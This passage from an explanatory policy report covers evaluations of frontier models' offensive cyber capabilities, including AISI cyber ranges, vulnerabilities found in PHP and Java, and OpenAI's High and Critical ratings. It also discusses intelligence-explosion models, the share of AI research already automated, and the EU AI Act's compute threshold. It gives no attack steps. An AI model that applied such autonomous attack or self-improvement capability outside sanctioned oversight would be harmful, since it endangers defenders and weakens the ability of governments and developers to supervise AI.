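The rise from 3 completions to 6 is weak evidence of progress over a month. With ten attempts each, two equally good models would differ by at least three completions about a quarter of the time. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) also identifies the newer version as the one Anthropic gave to companies on April 7. If so, AISI's April report described a weaker model than the one those companies were already using.

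A small improvement in a model's success rate on each step can greatly increase how often it finishes the whole simulation. If every step were equally hard and an attempt ended at the first failure, a model that succeeded at 95.3 percent of steps would complete 16 steps on average and finish 22 percent of its attempts. At 97.6 percent, it would average 22 steps and finish 46 percent. Those step averages match Opus 4.6 and the first Mythos Preview, respectively, so under these assumptions Mythos Preview fails about half as often on each step.

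Both models finished less often than this, probably because some steps are much harder than others. A model that cannot get past one hard step never finishes. Still, anyone following the average number of steps completed could have seen before Mythos Preview that the best model was already getting halfway.

The simulated networks were also easy targets because nobody was defending them and the models were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had network access, but could not tell from the tests how the model would do against well-defended ones.

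### How far ahead of the trend

AISI also estimates time horizons for cyber tasks, using an 80 percent success rate. In November 2025, it estimated that these horizons were doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was every 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Over the two years that a law might take, task length would grow eightfold at the first rate and about 34-fold at the second.

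According to AISI, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded both" trends. AISI could not tell whether the two models were an isolated break or part of a new, faster trend. It also could not measure well how far they were above the earlier trends, because only six of its tasks take people eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even though AISI deliberately limited how much text the model could process.

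Epoch AI estimated the size of the lead by combining about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a version of the ECI that covers only cybersecurity. On this index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was 2 to 3 months ahead. The index includes AISI's tests, so it only partly confirms AISI's findings. A seven-month lead is far too small to register in AI Impacts' historical study, but it is longer than AISI's latest doubling time.

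The benchmarks mostly measure exploit development, or turning a known flaw into a working attack. It is less clear that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at finding flaws, the claim that made headlines. Epoch AI found that 21 organizations reported 142 percent more serious vulnerabilities in April than the 2025 average, and 262 percent more in May. But Anthropic had promised its partners up to $100 million in free use of the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on looking. In curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

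In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about language models, objects to treating Mythos Preview as a leap. He cites a graph by Naam that shows Mythos "not actually far off trend" on the general ECI. He also complains that METR's best-known chart uses a threshold of only 50 percent success. That objection is weaker for cyber tasks, since AISI requires 80 percent and Mythos Preview solved the longest tasks every time.

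His point about the ECI is compatible with a jump in cybersecurity, because a general index averages many skills. Suppose cyber tests made up a tenth of such an index. A model seven months ahead on those tests and exactly on trend for everything else would be only about three weeks ahead overall. (The ECI is not a simple average, so this is only an illustration.)

A second explanation is that the model crossed a threshold. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* attributes its cyber skill to its general ability to understand and modify complex software. If that is right, an ordinary improvement in general ability was enough for the model to complete attacks that earlier models had left unfinished. An official who watched only the general index would have had no reason to expect trouble in cybersecurity in particular.

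Later results make an isolated break look less likely. AISI spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no way in deliberately left for an attacker. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that both OpenAI models had solved it in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR had tested in June, never solved it.

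The five-hour time in the headlines was GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the model's median as 15.4 hours and $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human team responded to the attack, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organization.

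The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI sees no evidence that the acceleration will slow. That is a reasonable reading of the trend's direction. But Zero Energy is a new test and most models have no score on it, so its results cannot show whether the doubling time is now three months or four.

### What officials knew, and when

The UK government had evidence of faster progress before Mythos Preview appeared. In February, AISI internally estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months, roughly half the earlier estimate. Outsiders had no access to the new figure until AISI published it in May.

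American officials also had some notice. About two weeks before the launch, Anthropic accidentally leaked a blog post that warned of models whose attacks would "far outpace the efforts of defenders". The company told the technology newsletter Platformer that it had briefed senior US officials before the launch, including some at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the government. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* says it was unclear whether the government had accepted Anthropic's offer to help evaluate the model. The columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

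On launch day, Anthropic gave access to partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. The same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell summoned bank chiefs to the Treasury to discuss the risk, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett confirmed the meeting on television, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026).

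A same-day reaction suggests the Treasury knew beforehand, and the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell has no doubt that the meeting grew out of Anthropic's talks with the government. But the warning was narrow. *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, a legal analysis in Notice & Comment, describes it as a private briefing for the heads of five banks.

Officials elsewhere took a little longer to respond. Ten days after the launch, The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026) reported that Mythos Preview was dominating the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund and World Bank in Washington. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, called it "a very serious challenge for all of us" and said global regulators would have to assess the threat rapidly. Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central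 Bank, said that everyone wanted a framework for such models but that she did not think one existed.

Canada is an example of how long the next step could take. Its finance minister, François-Philippe Champagne, said in April that the model was serious enough to warrant every finance minister's attention, according to The News International's *Global banking crisis ahead?* In July, the country's banking regulator warned its largest institutions about advanced models, according to The News International's *Canadian regulator warns banks of cyber threats, citing Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026), published 14 weeks after the launch. In May, the Trump administration appeared to rethink its opposition to regulating AI, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*.

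These delays are short for lawmaking, but whether they were short enough depends on how quickly other developers could catch up. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Platformer in April that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would match the leading models at finding flaws in about six months. AISI later found that two recent open models performed about as well on cyber tests as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Fourteen weeks is about half to four-fifths of that lead. An open model might need longer to match Mythos Preview if it really was a jump, but GPT-5.5, a competitor's closed model, had equaled Mythos Preview's first result on The Last Ones by May.

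Faster warnings would not have removed every delay. *Expanding Project Glasswing*, which Anthropic published in June when it widened access, described checking, disclosing and fixing the flaws as the new bottleneck. Even a government that learns of a dangerous model on the first day has to wait for software maintainers to write the fixes and for thousands of organizations to install them.

### OpenAI's High and Critical ratings

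OpenAI rates its models for dangerous skills under its Preparedness Framework, which has two levels, High and Critical. In the 2025 version, a model rates High in cybersecurity if it removes existing limits on the scale of attacks, for example by automating them against reasonably well-protected targets. A model can rate Critical by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026 and rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in September.

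OpenAI gave one of its own models a High rating two months before Mythos Preview, but the rating does not seem to have prepared financial officials. The Irish Times reported on April 17 that, until just over a week earlier, most policymakers had expected the Washington meetings to focus on the Middle East, private credit and government debt. Anthropic's decision to withhold a model put AI on the agenda, which OpenAI's rating had not done.

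The ratings also give little information about how fast models are improving. An official who knew in February that a model was rated High could not tell from the rating whether Critical was seven months or three years away. AISI's estimate that task length doubles every 4.7 months was more useful, since it implied that task length would nearly triple between February and September. But to forecast when a model would reach Critical, someone would still have had to specify which task length corresponds to that rating.

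The Critical rating was a clearer signal. It came about three months before AISI published the Zero Energy results, which fit the definition well because the models received only an objective and worked out new techniques on their own. But testers evidently could not predict from the rating which tests Astra would pass. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said after the result that he had expected Zero Energy to hold "for a lot longer".

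OpenAI's Critical rating also came too late for some dangers. In October, software maintainers disclosed two serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind about 70 percent of websites. A researcher had found one of them with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that failed every attempt at Zero Energy. A model can be dangerous at finding single flaws in widely used software while still failing to complete a whole attack. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Critical PHP Flaws*, OpenAI says it helped coordinate the response over the preceding two months, so the work began before it rated Astra Critical.

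That response gave security agencies something specific to act on. OpenAI and its partners contacted CISA, the White House and agencies abroad, and helped prepare protections before the disclosure. But the flaws did not stay completely secret. ITPro's *CISA urges federal agencies to patch after PHP exploits observed* reports that the internet company Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts to use them in the hours before the announcement, and millions afterward. On October 26, five days after the fix came out, CISA gave federal agencies until October 29 to install it.

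In November, the security startup Calif disclosed flaws in Java, which 90 percent of Fortune 500 companies use, and said it had found them with OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber. It had told Java's owner, Oracle, a month earlier and worked with government agencies in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, according to Business Standard's *Oracle's Java software faces major cyber threat, US agency issues warning*. Oracle released its fix the same day CISA issued a public warning.

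## AI that speeds up AI research

In cybersecurity, Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend. Some researchers expect much larger breaks from that trend once AI systems do most AI research, because each improvement would help produce the next. They call this self-sustaining acceleration an intelligence explosion. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow if a machine could design better machines than people can. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that it might not, because new ideas may get harder to find faster than the machines get better at finding them.

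### Few large insights or many small steps

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn about the dangers of advanced AI, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano both expect progress to be extremely fast once AI matches people at research. They have argued for years about what happens before then.

Christiano expects AI to improve in many small steps. Most inventions still work somewhat if one component is missing, so before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, which will already have changed the world. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* discusses a test he proposed, which is whether the world economy will double in size over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He put the chance that it would at about two in three. A four-year doubling means growth of 19 percent a year, compared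 with about 3 percent today, so even in the outcome Christiano calls "slow", the world economy would grow far faster than it ever has.

Yudkowsky expects a few large insights to matter most, and thinks the last one could cause a sudden break from the trend in AI progress. For example, AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, added only a little to existing techniques but broke the trend in Go. Similarly, chimpanzees have most of the brain design that humans have, but not a proportional share of human achievements such as reaching the Moon. He also expects regulation to keep weaker AI systems from changing the economy much, so economic growth could look normal until the break.

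Christiano replies that developers select AI systems for usefulness, whereas evolution did not select apes for their ability to build technology, so the usefulness of AI should rise more steadily. Yudkowsky answers that the human case still shows that a small change in design can produce many new skills at once. He is right that this can happen, but we can infer little from a single example about how often it happens or how close AI is to such a point.

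The record so far looks more like Christiano's view. METR's time horizons and the ECI have risen in many steps, and faster since about 2024. But this is weak evidence against Yudkowsky, who expects that people will always be able to find smooth-looking precursors to a break, at least in hindsight. That also makes his view hard to test in advance. The economic test is also unresolved, since world output has not yet doubled in four years or in one.

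Progress can be fast and still continuous. Suppose a measure's first doubling takes four months, and the next three take three months, two months and one. The measure rises 16-fold in ten months without a jump. Jumps can also be easy to predict, as when a company releases one much better model every January. An official planning a law needs to know whether past progress is a good guide to future progress and how much time a warning would give, and can't learn either just from being told that progress is continuous.

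### Arguments for a jump near human-level AI

In 2018, AI Impacts reviewed eleven arguments for expecting a jump in AI capabilities around the arrival of AGI. It found none of them convincing but considered the question open. The table lists the main arguments, except for the intelligence explosion.

| Reason to expect a jump | AI Impacts' reply |
|---|---|
| Small changes to ape brains produced humans | Evolution was not selecting for what humans are good at, and shared skills such as language may explain much of the gap |
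| Intelligence may depend on one simple algorithm that someone will suddenly find | People have discovered many simple things, and jumps were still rare |
| The owner of one human-level system could quickly run a huge number of copies | The copies would replace slightly worse software that already ran in many copies |
| The first AGI might start at a high level on some entirely new measure | If the measure mattered, an older and broader one, such as profit, would jump too |
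| A system that can replace a person will be far better than people at parts of the job | People can usually use a machine's strengths before it can replace them |
| A small technical gain might cross a threshold beyond which AI is much more valuable | Developers would spend more to reach such a threshold, and the cost would offset much of the gain |
| AI might go from slightly worse than people to slightly better | People's abilities vary widely, and so does the comparison from task to task |

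Several of these replies rely on large jumps having been rare in earlier technologies, which is weak evidence about smaller jumps. The reply about valuable thresholds also assumes that developers can anticipate the threshold. Claude Mythos Preview may have crossed such a threshold in cybersecurity through general improvement alone, without Anthropic spending extra to reach it.

AI Impacts noted that an intelligence explosion would not strictly be a discontinuity, because each step would be only a little faster than the last, though it might look like one to people living through it. AI Impacts doubted that an explosion would happen, since feedback loops are common and very rarely come to dominate. However, it said it would find the argument strong if quantitative models of the feedback suggested very fast growth. Researchers have since built several such models.

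### The reactor analogy

People who expect an explosion often compare AI research to a nuclear reactor. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The multiplication factor is the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the previous one. Below 1, the reaction dies out, and above 1 it grows. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, from the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book Yudkowsky co-wrote, points out that nothing unusual happens to the uranium when the factor passes 1. Adding a little more uranium moves the factor smoothly from just below 1 to just above it.

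A factor just above 1 is hard to tell from one just below it at first. If the number of neutrons is multiplied by 0.99 each generation, a thousand neutrons become about 900 after ten generations and almost none after a thousand. With a factor of 1.01, they become about 1,100 after ten generations and about 21 million after a thousand. The analogy therefore describes growth that starts when the factor passes 1 and gets faster and faster, rather than a jump at that point.

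*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a number that compares how strongly AI progress feeds back into AI research with how quickly further progress becomes harder. If the number is above 1, an improvement leads to larger improvements in later development cycles. This could begin before anyone notices an acceleration. Progress can also be fast without it, for example because companies are buying more computing power. The point at which the number reaches 1 depends on the whole research process, so it need not come at any particular level of model ability.

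The weakness of the analogy is that physicists can measure a reactor's multiplication factor as it approaches the critical point, while nobody has measured the equivalent for AI research nearly as well. The AI factor could also fall back below 1 as research gets harder.

### The returns to research

The simplest model of an intelligence explosion needs two quantities. I is the total amount of research done so far, and A is the efficiency of AI systems, here meaning how much research they can do with a fixed amount of computing power. Suppose AI systems do all the research and the amount of computing power never changes:

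A = I^r

dI/dt = c × A = c × I^r

In the first line, efficiency grows as research accumulates. The exponent r, the return to research, is the number of times efficiency doubles when total research doubles. In the second line, the speed of research is proportional to efficiency, with constant c.

Each doubling of total research requires twice as much new work as the last, but the AI systems doing it are 2^r times as efficient, so it takes 2^(1−r) times as long. The table shows the results if the first doubling takes a year.

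| Return r | Second doubling | Sixth doubling | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 13.8 months | 24 months | Slower than exponential |
| 1.0 | 12 months | 12 months | Exponential |
| 1.2 | 10.4 months | 6 months | Faster than exponential, infinite after 7.7 years |
| 1.9 | 6.4 months | 16 days | Faster than exponential, infinite after 2.2 years |

A feedback loop alone is not enough for an explosion. With a return of 0.8, AI systems keep improving the research that improves them, but progress slows down.

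The infinities show only that the model must stop applying at some point. With a return of 1.9, the fourth doubling would take less than two months, but a single training run can take three months or more. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth can head toward infinity at a finite date only if the time per feedback loop rapidly approaches zero. It also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite, which could be just as hard for a legislature to keep up with.

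Estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. They come from comparing how fast software improved with how fast research effort grew. A study of computer chess gives a central estimate of 0.83, while a study by Ho and Whitfill gives 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. All three estimates have wide margins of error and are based on research done by people.

The most prominent recent case for taking an explosion seriously is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026). Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They calculate that if AI research became fully automated, r stayed within Ho and Whitfill's range and nothing else slowed progress, it would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

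The condition that nothing else gets in the way is a large one. Chan and colleagues discuss several possible obstacles besides diminishing returns:

- Researchers need computing power to test ideas. If the tests must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited evidence suggests that better software alone could not cause an explosion.
- Developers may run short of data, especially in fields such as biology, where experiments are slow and costly.
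- Some research tasks may be hard to automate, and nobody has good data on which ones.
- Training runs take months, although developers can also keep improving a model after its main training run.

They conclude that AI has not yet raised research productivity enough to trigger an explosion but is probably approaching that point. Their evidence that an explosion could happen is stronger than their evidence for any particular date.

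Economic growth could also strengthen the feedback, because a richer economy can pay for more research. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) simulate an economy in which AI does all software research and 5 percent of the research in other sectors, and find that growth becomes infinite within six years. The simulation assumes full automation of software research, which is the step most in doubt, so it does not predict explosive growth six years from now.

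### Two returns instead of one

Measuring research ability with a single number implies, oddly, that enough first-year students could do better AI research than the best researcher in the field. Tadepalli, an economist at the Centre for the Governance of AI, avoids this in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) by splitting the return r into a return to capability and a return to efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of computing power.

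Neither kind of progress can replace the other. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people hold up everything else. If only capability improves, a company has to spread the same computers over more tasks and gains no extra research workers. An explosion therefore requires both returns to exceed 1, and the smaller one sets the long-run pace. Tadepalli estimates them as ratios of growth rates:

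efficiency return = efficiency growth / growth of research staff = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

capability return = (k × s × time-horizon growth) / ((1 − σ) × growth of research staff) = 3.45

The growth rates are in logarithmic units per year, so 0.92 means that efficiency rises about 2.5-fold. Tadepalli takes the growth of time horizons from METR's 131-day doubling time. The other inputs are:

- k, set at 1.31, describes how research work is divided between short and long tasks. At this value, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that still needs people.
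- s, set at 0.46, is the share of time-horizon growth that came from better software, since the model holds computing power fixed.
- σ, set at 0.61, measures how far extra work on one task can make up for too little work on another.

Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from ranges that cover the published evidence. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49 percent of them. He warns that the 49 percent figure depends on the ranges he chose, so it is not the probability of an explosion. His more robust result is that efficiency was the smaller return in 80 percent of the draws.

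The main uncertainty is how fast efficiency is growing. Tadepalli combines four estimates. One uses the falling price of running open models at a fixed score on a science exam, which implies a 3.2-fold gain per year after adjusting for better hardware. Used alone, it would give an efficiency return of 1.36. Another counts only improvements that help models of every size equally, about 2.6-fold over eleven years, and would give a return of 0.10. Relying on this estimate instead of the first is enough to change the forecast from an explosion to a slowdown.

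The model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, one of the obstacles that Chan and colleagues take most seriously. That makes an explosion look easier. But it assumes that AI never automates all research and that superhuman research judgment only increases efficiency, which could make an explosion look harder.

Naam objects that benchmarks overstate ability on real work. This would not change the formula's result if every real-world horizon were a fixed fraction of METR's, because the formula uses the growth rate of time horizons. With the other inputs unchanged, the capability return would fall below 1 only if horizons took about 15 months or longer to double. Naam also argues that real-world ability is growing much more slowly than benchmark performance. If so, capability could become the smaller return.

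### What the companies have measured

Anthropic has published the most direct measure of how much AI research is already automated. Its staff sorted the company's research into 378 categories, weighted each by the time people spent on it, and rated how automated it was. The share that Claude "leads", with only high-level human supervision, rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August.

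The company used its own models to make the ratings. It published only totals, so outsiders cannot check whether the ratings were too high. The index also counts work only once it reaches a certain level of automation. If many categories approached that level together, the index could rise suddenly even if automation improved gradually, as can happen on benchmarks that give credit only for exact answers.

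AI can also do a large share of research work without making progress much faster. If Claude did its 26 percent of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be larger because Claude also helps with the rest. Anthropic's models wrote over 80 percent of the company's approved code by May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025, but writing code is only part of research.

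Anthropic has reported no sustained twofold acceleration. METR later used Anthropic's own version of the ECI to estimate a 1.9-fold speed-up, with an uncertainty interval that includes a doubling. But scores on that index also rise when Anthropic uses more computing power, so they do not show how much of the acceleration came from AI doing research. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic writes "We are not there yet" about AI that can develop its own successor without people.

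Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the feedback. They estimate that acceleration would become self-sustaining if each one-point rise in the ECI made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They put the actual figure at around 9 percent since the launch of coding agents, based on reported gains in engineers' productivity. Over five points, which is one doubling of the time horizon by Naam's rule of thumb, productivity would double at 15 percent per point and rise by about half at 9 percent. They conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough", though it appears to be getting stronger.

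In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call this calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Even during one, AI might improve mainly at AI research and similar tasks, while its effect on the wider economy grew more slowly. Cunningham and colleagues call these narrow and broad capabilities. A government could therefore see little change in productivity or employment early in an acceleration.

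### What outsiders can see

Most of the data that would settle these questions exist only inside a few companies.

| Question | Visible from outside | Known only inside |
|---|---|---|
| How fast are models improving? | Scores and time horizons of released models | Results from unreleased models |
| How fast is AI getting cheaper to run? | Prices of open models at a fixed score | Efficiency of the newest models |
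| How much research does AI do? | Totals that companies choose to publish | Ratings of individual tasks, and the share of technical advances that came from AI |
| What is holding research back? | Rough staff numbers and total spending | How spending is divided among staff, data, experiments and running AI researchers |
| Do people still check the work? | Incidents that companies disclose | Rules for supervision, and internal incident reports |

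The outside signs also tend to come late. A released model shows how well research was going months earlier, while a company can start using a new model for its own research before anyone else knows the model exists. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, consider the automation of AI research the most relevant early sign of rapid gains. They warn that outsiders' attempts to infer it from indirect signals would be "far less reliable" than monitoring by the companies. (Language models drafted most of the RAND report, with people directing and checking the work.)

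Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments rethink any plan based on slow progress if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. Officials would need the companies' cooperation to know when that happened. Chan and colleagues find that current reporting rules either do not adequately cover AI used for research inside a company or do not specify which measurements companies must report. Even annual reports could come too late. Anthropic's index rose from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months, so a government relying on them could have learned of the rise only after it was over.

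## The EU AI Act and China's chatbot rules

Governments need legal powers to make companies share such information. When OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, the European Union had been writing an AI law for 19 months, and China had issued rules for AI-generated media five days earlier. Neither had planned for a general-purpose chatbot that anyone could use. China had new rules in force less than nine months after the release. The EU's duties for developers of general-purpose models began 32 months after the release, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, could not enforce them for another year.

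| Date | Step | Months after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act | −19 |
| January 2023 | China's deep synthesis rules take effect | 1 |
| April 2023 | China publishes a draft on generative AI | 4 |
| August 2023 | China's generative AI measures take effect | 8 |
| August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force | 20 |
| August 2025 | Duties begin for developers of general-purpose models | 32 |
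| August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties | 44 |
| December 2027 | Duties begin for most high-risk systems (originally August 2026) | 60 |
| August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk systems inside regulated products (originally August 2027) | 68 |

### Where the EU's time went

The 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by their use. A system that helped decide who got a job or a loan was high-risk and subject to strict requirements, whatever technology it contained. Chatbots fitted this scheme badly because they have no single use. *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes how lawmakers responded to ChatGPT by adding parallel rules for general-purpose models, which they identify by training compute.

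However, the technology already existed when the Commission made its proposal. OpenAI had released GPT-3 ten months earlier, and players of AI Dungeon soon found that it would discuss any topic. In November 2022, ChatGPT let the public use such a model for free. Counting from GPT-3's release, the EU's duties took about five years, and almost half of that time had passed before ChatGPT appeared. The drafters would have learned more from watching GPT-3's users than from a forecast of benchmark scores.

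Much of the later delay was deliberate. Lawmakers gave developers a year to prepare for their duties and delayed the Commission's enforcement powers by another year. These two years make up more than half of the time between ChatGPT's release and the start of enforcement. Companies needed time to prepare and the Commission had to hire staff, but models kept improving. GPT-4o, released three months before the Act entered into force, had a time horizon of minutes, while Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested five months before enforcement began, had one of at least 16 hours.

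Developers already had duties under the Act when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, but the Commission could not yet compel the company to provide access to the model. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that Anthropic declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. A Commission spokesperson said it would secure access "if needed" once its powers began in August. Anthropic did voluntarily offer ENISA access, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

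The high-risk rules were delayed by different problems, which could have arisen without a sudden advance in AI. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law in which the European Parliament and the Council of the EU moved the dates, attributes the delay to late technical standards, which would show companies how to comply, and to member states that were slow to set up their supervisory authorities.

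Politics determined how the EU dealt with the missing standards. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed tying the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards or other support. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead. They also extended concessions for small firms to somewhat larger ones, partly to help European companies grow. Lobbying may have influenced these choices, but lawmakers are unlikely to have recorded it in the law's preamble, where they explain their own reasons.

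The Omnibus also showed that the EU could change a law fairly quickly. It entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to the National Law Review, about eight months after it was proposed and six days before the original high-risk deadline. During the negotiations, lawmakers added a ban on AI systems that make realistic sexual images of people without their consent, in response to the spread of "nudification" apps. The ban applies from December 2026. In comments compiled by the Council of the EU (2026), Finland had objected that new bans would complicate the negotiations and push adoption closer to August. The deadline therefore encouraged lawmakers to act quickly but was also a reason not to address new problems in the Omnibus.

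### The 10²⁵ FLOP threshold

The Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those "with systemic risk", roughly those that match or exceed the most advanced models. Their developers must test them, reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, regulators presume that a model is this capable if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can also argue that the model does not belong in this group, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

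The number made sense in 2023, when GPT-4 was the leading model and had used an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in training. A developer can calculate training compute before anyone can test the finished model. Caputo (2025) adds in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that pretraining, the main training run on huge amounts of text, requires chips and energy that regulators can track. Pretraining also kept the number of leading developers small, so regulators could avoid burdening everyone else.

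But the threshold is based on the assumption that developers make models more capable mainly by training them with more compute. Models can also perform better by using more compute when they answer. For example, o3 scored higher on ARC-AGI when it made more attempts per puzzle, although its training compute stayed the same. The reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason is a form of training and arguably counts toward the threshold, but Caputo thinks the Act's wording would have to be stretched considerably to cover everything that makes reasoning models capable.

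More efficient training also weakens the threshold. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of ability every year, a model as capable as GPT-4 that took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train in 2023 would take only 2.5 × 10²⁴ in 2026, a quarter of the threshold. Developers can also use distillation, which trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) lists distillation, efficiency and reinforcement learning among the developments that undermine compute thresholds.

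Epoch AI found that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier OpenAI model. A company's newest flagship therefore no longer has to be the one with the most training compute, which makes compute a worse guide to which models are the most advanced. GPT-5 could still be well above 10²⁵ FLOP, so the rule may still cover it.

Caputo also suggests that pretraining might be running out of data. He cites an estimate that the world has about 300 trillion tokens of text, while leading models had used around 15 trillion. These figures alone do not imply that a limit was close, because they would allow a 20-fold increase in data and, if developers increased model size in proportion, about a 400-fold increase in training compute. Caputo acknowledges that experts disagreed about whether a limit was close. His criticism of the threshold does not depend on such a limit, because other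 methods can make models more capable even if pretraining continues to work.

The Commission's guidelines leave another gap, because a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original model took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, another company could use up to 10²⁵ FLOP, as much as the Act's threshold, to train it to reason, and still not take on those duties. The Act's focus on "models" also fits poorly with agents, whose abilities depend partly on the tools and software around the model.

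The threshold also covers a growing number of models that are far from the frontier. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models were likely to exceed it in the coming months. Raising the threshold would exclude most of these but miss more of the small, efficient models, and lowering it would do the reverse. A higher threshold would therefore work best if the Commission also designated capable smaller models individually.

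The definition also compares a model with "the most advanced models", so one that qualified in 2023 may no longer qualify once more capable models are released, although it can still do everything it could do then. The definition suits a regulator that wants to concentrate on new dangers, but it is a poor measure of whether a model is safe.

### What the Commission has done about the threshold

The Act allows for some of these problems. The Commission must adjust the threshold as technology changes, and can do so through a delegated act, a secondary rule that does not require a new law. It can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

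In July, Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the news service MLex that the Commission planned to brief member states on an update in September. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, and Bengio and other experts also supported a revision. The Commission's research arm then published six reports on general-purpose models, including work on compute thresholds, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025).

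LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal list from early 2026 that included a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. In April, the Commission still had not committed to a new number, although governments and experts had urged it to act. Companies benefit from knowing in advance which rules will apply to them, and frequent changes to the threshold would make that harder. But slow legislation does not explain this delay, because the Commission already had the power to change the threshold.

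Designation doesn't seem to have filled the gap. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, reports that the same internal list gave low priority to the criteria for designating models. The Commission can still designate models using the general criteria in the Act's annex. The European Commission's *Article 52* also requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, which would let outsiders check how it uses its power to designate.

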